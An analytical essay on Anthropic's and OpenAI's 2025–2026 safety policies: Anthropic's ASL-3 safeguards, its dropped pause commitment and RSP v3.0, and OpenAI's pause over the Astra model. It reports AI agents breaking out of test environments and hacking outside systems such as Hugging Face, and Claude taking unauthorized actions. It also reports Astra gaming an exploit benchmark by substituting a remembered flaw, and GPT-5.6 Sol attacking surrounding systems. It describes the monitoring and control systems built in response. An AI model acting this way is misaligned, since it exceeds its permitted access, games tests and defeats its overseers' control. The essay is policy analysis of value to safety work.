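Whether Anthropic met its own standard depends on how one reads it. The RSP required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm, and it acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It rejected them partly because disproportionate measures might detract from its other work on reducing risk. Karnofsky later made this displacement argument about the whole policy. The classifiers meet the standard as Anthropic reads it, because a novice can no longer copy a working prompt from the internet, but they would fail a standard that required stopping a skilled and patient attacker.

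The focus on novices leaves another gap. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed that September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research.

### Whether the models could help a novice in the laboratory

Blocking a model's advice reduces risk only if the advice would have worked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether such advice helps novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly the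 kind of help that ASL-3 was supposed to block.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

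| Measure | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect but can't exclude a moderate one. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

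Forecasters had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it. Test scores had encouraged such expectations. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices do benefit a great deal from AI on biology tasks done entirely at a computer, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models of about the same generation raised their accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%.

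One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text can't teach, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same problems, so any protection that bad advice provided is disappearing.

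Other work also suggests that AI could make biological misuse easier. Leading models now match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, and an older OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills anyway. However, in a trial described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection found that neither its own Beam model nor a rival, Kimi K3, materially helped novices. That trial was small, and participants only wrote plans.

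No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The classifiers probably prevented little harm in their first months. The better argument for them is that Anthropic needed a year to get from its first paper to a version that used little compute and rarely blocked innocent users, so if it had waited for proof that models were dangerous, it would have started that work too late.

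### Slowing the theft of a model

ASL-3 also included a security standard against theft of the model's weights, and Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls to meet it. Most were established practice at other security-conscious companies. For instance, an employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

The unusual control, which Anthropic calls "egress bandwidth controls", limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that this limit can make them slow to steal. If the weights filled one terabyte, for example, copying them out would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. That delay would give the security team time to notice the traffic and block it, even if an intruder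 had broken through the other defences.

The controls were only preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard to complete a theft before someone noticed. Setting up the controls had already forced staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which also helped them detect other intrusions.

### Two readings of the security standard

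Karnofsky reports that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company was trying to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. He believes Anthropic probably met this lower requirement even without its limits on outgoing data, which were the most distinctive work done in the standard's name.

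The written policy supports the lower reading. Version 2.2 of the RSP lists "internal employees" among the attackers that Anthropic must guard against, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders. These are people who, whatever their skill, have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic put this version into effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that it had met the standard.

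The standard expanded Anthropic's security effort. When Anthropic activated it, 5.2% of employees worked on security, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. That was just inside the range the company had forecast. Karnofsky considers the added capacity a clear gain. He is less certain about the emphasis on protecting model weights, which he had encouraged, and calls the limits on outgoing data a "pretty good bet", though debatable.

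Karnofsky fears that Anthropic neglected general security work, which consists of many small improvements against a wider range of attacks. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued for more attention to sabotage, such as an intruder secretly altering a model during training so that it serves someone else's interests. A limit on outgoing data does little against that, because the intruder doesn't need to take anything out. General security work also helps protect the weights, since a thief may well start with a stolen password or an infected laptop. But Karnofsky presents the neglect only as a worry, and he names no security project that Anthropic delayed or dropped.

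## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place at a cost it considered reasonable. The protections for the next thresholds would have been far harder to build, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if its models reached those thresholds before the protections were in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which contains no such commitment.

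### What the next thresholds would have required

Since March 2025 the RSP had listed three higher thresholds. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI development. According to GovAI, Anthropic took AI R&D-5 to mean making two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

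Anthropic had left the protections at ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the policy to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers at CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. The only ways Karnofsky could think of to be ready in time were to stop developing AI, potentially for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

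To show the size of the problem, Anthropic cited RAND, an American research institute that has published a scale of security levels for model weights. RAND describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when the theft is a top priority for them, as "currently not possible". However, GovAI matches the old ASL-4 security standard to the level below, Security Level 4, so RAND's statement does not establish that Anthropic's next requirement was impossible.

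Habryka, one of Anthropic's critics, offers better evidence on that point. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he says he told people for years that Anthropic could not secure its weights against state-backed hackers. Employees replied that the company was on track to do so and would pause if it failed. Habryka thought this was absurd because practically no large IT project has ever been that secure. Since the new policy's lead author and a hostile critic agree, the requirement was probably out of reach for any company that also wanted to keep training frontier models.

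The commitment to pause also did little to motivate safety work. Karnofsky reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared once staff turned to ASL-4. They could either pursue long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope that the thresholds remained far off.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to meet demanding standards while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI accepts that this collective action problem is real. Karnofsky doubts that every company would slow down even if each could count on the others to do so, because some firms not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories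 in different countries to stop together, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

The old policy had already allowed for this problem. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, it widened that exception into the escape clause. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and used the clause if it needed to.

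GovAI thinks that would have been worse, because it would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Karnofsky adds that few people would have been alarmed if Anthropic had announced it was using the clause, and that other developers would have learned they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also did not want staff to work from two incompatible plans, one for the protections they could build and another for those the RSP required.

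These are good reasons for not waiting until the last moment. But a company using the clause would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly, which has value even if few people listen. Version 3.0 keeps part of this duty. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must discuss in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it did to alert the public and policymakers. GovAI doubts that such a report would draw nearly as strong a reaction as a pause.

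GovAI also points out that if competition is the core problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it was in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside auditing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

### The zone of ambiguity

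Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company could add protections and then use its evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. The evidence was seldom clear enough. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

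Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince the world. He expects the risks to remain ambiguous for a long time. He argues that a company that paused during this period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money.

The ambiguity was real, and it had spread beyond biology. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

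But this argument is about how well a pause would persuade outsiders, and it gives no reason to think the models are less dangerous. Under the old RSP, Anthropic was also supposed to err on the side of caution in uncertain cases, as it did with ASL-3. That rule became a problem only because the next protections were so expensive. Anthropic more or less acknowledges this by attributing the rewrite to a combination of ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could easily meet alone.

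### Pressure on the risk assessments

Karnofsky's third reason is that the commitment created pressure against honest assessments inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that protections were on schedule. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

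Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, but it is more believable because it is awkward for an employee to admit. The admission also casts some doubt on judgements Anthropic made under the old rules. The Opus 4.6 decision, for example, was partly subjective, and a different answer would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

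Version 3.0 relieves the pressure by removing the commitment to pause. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and let outsiders judge when it applied, but it requires outside review only for extremely capable models. Karnofsky's reasons are that hardly anyone has experience of such reviews, that a company has little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer when the evidence is secret, and that suitable reviewers are scarce. They are scarce because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. He concedes that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and says that a shortage of time is part of the reason it doesn't.

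### Choosing targets a company can reach

Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that a public safety goal works best if it is ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning that it will still look worthwhile when circumstances change. By this standard, the jailbreak work did best, the ASL-3 security work was mixed, and the ASL-4 goals were nowhere near achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his personal record than the world record.

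For each goal in the new policy, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was feasible. It also tried to imagine situations in which it would regret the commitment because the same effort could have reduced more risk elsewhere. This was a direct attempt to keep required work from displacing more useful work, and the old Responsible Scaling Policy had no similar step.

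However, a company can meet every achievable goal and still run an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had based its old requirements on what would keep the risk low, and Karnofsky says the new approach is incompatible with doing that. The consequences of missing a goal are also milder. Staff can expect embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, whereas under the old policy the company might have had to stop training models. Karnofsky thinks the milder consequences will be enough because the goals are more specific, but he calls this an open question.

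### What changed in version 3.0

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is modest. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards at a similar cost. The second list contains much of what the company had previously promised to do alone. The table summarises the main differences, most of them from GovAI's comparison.

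| Subject | Old RSP | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No commitment to pause |
| Security against state-backed theft | Company requirement at ASL-4 | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with an affirmative case at the lower one | One threshold, close to the old upper one |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
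| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed without explanation |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | New category |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. For future protections, the old policy started with demanding safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less. The company now starts with lighter safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

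Two new documents are supposed to make up for the dropped commitments. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic says it will grade its own progress.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are, given their abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the protections in place. The report must also cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the old RSP, Anthropic only had to tell them about such decisions.

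### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. When he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, he says, they denied it and pointed to the RSP as the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

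As an example, Habryka quotes an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger answered that he had only been correcting someone who said the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause, and that the text had been perfectly clear about this. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the condition for pausing as soon as that condition is met. Hubinger is right about the text, which always allowed revisions. But people who ask when a company would pause generally want to know what it will do, and Habryka's complaint is fair if employees answered them by citing a document they knew could change.

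Karnofsky told another commenter that he had always expected if-then commitments to work by influencing public policy, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses alongside them. Habryka largely agrees and says the charge of misleading people doesn't apply to Karnofsky. Karnofsky wishes Anthropic had made the change sooner because, in his view, the old rules were distorting safety work every day. He thinks a company would set a much worse example by abandoning its promise only when the promise was about to take effect. He also wants people to judge revisions on their merits and not presume that loosening a commitment is dishonourable.

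Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regards the change as a breach of trust. He also doubts that what remains can bind the company. Anthropic now promises to make a good argument before it releases a dangerous model, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "They decide what is a good argument." He concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments about releases. The parts he expects to matter most are the Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the power of certain executives, the board and the Trust to block big advances in capability.

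GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They became more positive after studying it, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggest some inexpensive remedies, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals. This would directly guard against displacement, because managers could not quietly move those people to other work. GovAI also worries that other companies, many of which copied the original RSP, will now drop their promises without offering new transparency in return.

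Habryka believes that if-then commitments shaped the careers of AI safety researchers more than any other decision, because they drew researchers into designing capability tests and policies when they could have campaigned for an immediate slowdown. He now considers that work largely wasted. He gives no figures, and another commenter defended METR's testing, arguing that the world needs independent experts who can say how dangerous AI systems are, whatever companies have promised. Still, if Habryka is even partly right, the frameworks displaced far more work outside the companies than inside them.

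### Later amendments and the first Roadmap goals

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, which took effect in April, the company stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly addresses GovAI's objection that Anthropic was assessing itself. In May the company revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July.

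By April Anthropic had also met two of its Roadmap goals. It had launched several "moonshot" research projects on security and written an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to meet, since the company only had to start the projects and write the report. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

A third, more demanding goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological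 weapons classifiers between April and September.

This is the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind, since its success was uncertain at the outset and it could reduce a serious risk. But Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result. It also moves completed and "meaningfully modified" goals to the same archive, so readers must check the notes to see which goals were completed.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

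On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this version of the passage with two earlier ones. In October the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

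Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it does not believe it is close to doing. Or it could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

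Anthropic based its decision on the second route, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the decision rests on the company's general direction. Outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. The decision may also not have been early, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by mid-July.

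The new policy requires rather little at this point. Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and have AI monitor it, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and report on all this in its Risk Reports. It also plans to surpass its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks, a goal it had already met a month earlier. Most of these plans were already on the Roadmap. The stronger measures, including making a convincing argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

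The old RSP would have required much more. The new threshold is close to AI R&D-5, which people understood to require security against state-backed thieves. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause training models of equal or greater ability. The match isn't exact, because the old thresholds applied to particular models, and Anthropic had decided that no current model qualified. But it was uncertain about Mythos 5.2, and the old rules called for caution in such cases.

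Anthropic might still not have paused, since it could have used the escape clause or rewritten the policy that week. But it would have had to do either in public, shortly before its shares began trading. As it was, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Karnofsky could fairly cite the declaration as evidence for his third argument, because Anthropic admitted to reaching a major threshold once doing so no longer had serious consequences for the company. Another possible explanation is that securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. In either case, the declaration is weaker evidence than it would have been under the old policy, when readers could have inferred that Anthropic was worried enough to accept those consequences.

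Anthropic also has strong commercial reasons to continue past this threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### Delays without a commitment

Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of its work in 2026. It had paused some training by the start of September (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances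 the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" required. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

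These delays resemble what the old RSP called for, since Anthropic held back models until it had better safeguards. They support Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. They also limit the argument from competition, because Anthropic judged that it could accept a delay alone, even though Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The argument remains much stronger against a pause lasting years, which is how long Karnofsky thought state-proof security would take.

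Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and presents Anthropic's restraint as an example that will push other companies to do better. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate", and that the company encourages its rivals to race by staying in front.

Under the old policy, Anthropic could have resumed training only after meeting a security standard, even if it had not yet fully defined that standard. Amodei says the company may extend the current delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, which leaves Anthropic to decide what would satisfy it.

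## OpenAI's pause over the Astra model in August 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still had a rule in 2026 that could require it to slow down. That August, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In the weeks around this finding, the company stopped part of its training and rebuilt the security of its research systems. It released the model on 3 September. This is the strongest candidate for a case where a capability threshold delayed a company's work and cost it money, although OpenAI was also under other pressure to take these steps.

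### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

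The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the April 2025 text contains no Critical standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. A broader rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and it also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level.

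An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

An escape clause also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports this claim. Anthropic's old clause set no such minimum, though a minimum that depends on the least careful developer could be very low. OpenAI did not invoke its clause in its announcements about Astra.

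### From the first warning to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI reached the preliminary conclusion that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical threshold, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls but let other work on the model continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of its own model's abilities.

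OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. That score may be too high, because when Astra failed to exploit one of the flaws, it recalled another from memory and used that instead, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after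 Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

These examples involve only a few kinds of software, whereas the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI therefore had some room to argue that Astra fell short, but did not do so. But finding that Astra met the threshold was less of a setback for OpenAI by then than it would have been in early August, because OpenAI announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.

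Astra became widely available two days later. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's posts describe several overlapping pauses. Some began after an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

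| Work that OpenAI paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Gradually, after a review of each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | No date given | After two weeks |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | No date given | 28 August |
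| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Announced 7 August | As each type of work met the controls; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

The largest training run stayed on hold for at least ten days after OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped. If it stopped when the two-week pause began, the hold lasted more than three weeks. However, OpenAI described the larger runs it held back longest as training for future versions of Astra, so the model it released in September did not depend on them.

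Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no figure on either. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face break-in, a separate expense, had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

The new monitoring could be a bigger burden than the pause. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and visible reasoning. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious boundary violation seems likely, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

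OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The increase is smaller as a share of all the computing power used in training, some of which goes to updating the model. If running the model took half of the total, for example, monitoring would add about 10%, or about five weeks of the same training over a year.

### Whether the threshold caused the pause

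The dates suggest that OpenAI stopped training before it reached its conclusion about Astra, rather than in response to finding a Critical model. OpenAI wrote on 18 August as though the two-week pause was over. If it lasted a full two weeks, it began by 4 August, at least two days before that conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places the pause "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's technical staff had spoken at a security conference earlier that week about slowing tests to improve security.

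OpenAI also had strong reasons to act even without a framework. Constantin counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A second break-in by a more capable model would have been very hard to explain to customers, courts or investors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

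Governments were also paying attention. An article on the website of US Representative Lieu's office covered the Astra announcement together with a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its safety practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. If OpenAI had ignored its own threshold, it might therefore have faced legal consequences as well as damage to its reputation.

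Anthropic provides a rough comparison. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 2 September the company had paused some training after its own agents hacked outside systems. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. An accident apparently led it to stop some work even without a threshold, so the Hugging Face incident alone might have led OpenAI to do the same.

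The threshold itself still had some effect. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It extended this to all tool use by Astra only after the early August finding. It also applied its strictest security controls to Astra because the model might be Critical. The system card describes the same sequence, with strict controls after the incident and stronger ones once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical.

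The framework also gave OpenAI a reason to disclose a dangerous ability in a model the public had not yet seen. An incident alone would have raised questions about OpenAI's security, but not necessarily about its next model's abilities. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision more broadly, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", a promise that does not depend on a particular threshold.

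The incident therefore probably caused most of the two-week pause, while the threshold probably made OpenAI extend and tighten the controls for one model. OpenAI's posts do not show how much each contributed to the hold on the largest run.

### Safeguards that OpenAI defined along the way

OpenAI had strengthened its defences against misuse with each model since February, when it released its first model with High cybersecurity abilities. But it worked out much of the protection for a Critical model after it suspected it had one. On 18 August, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements and would "evolve" its framework. It had expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, but it did not point to a finished standard for that level.

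Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the instruction to halt development took effect. On a strict reading, development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, because there was a serious possibility that the company needed a Critical standard, and it had not published one. On a lenient reading, the instruction applied only once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI could argue that its new controls amounted to the missing standard. Its conduct fits the lenient reading, since it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls.

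Outsiders can't easily say which reading is correct, because the standard that matters is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already criticized even the High standard as "super vague" and unclear about what level of assurance would suffice. In August, OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the tests and decided that the safeguards had passed. A standard written in 2025 might have been wrong about what a model like Astra needed, as Karnofsky would point out, but outsiders could have compared the result with it.

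On 28 September, weeks after the release, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It offered some initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to put such practices into writing.

### Whether the new controls reduced serious risk

The controls addressed a failure that had just happened, so they were not a low-impact requirement. Isolating the training systems would have been worthwhile even if Astra had turned out to be poor at hacking. The published tests also show that the model improved, with Astra refusing 91.5% of requests designed to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

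Another test checked whether the models would attack the surrounding computer systems when a hacking task was too difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in more than half of the trials, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

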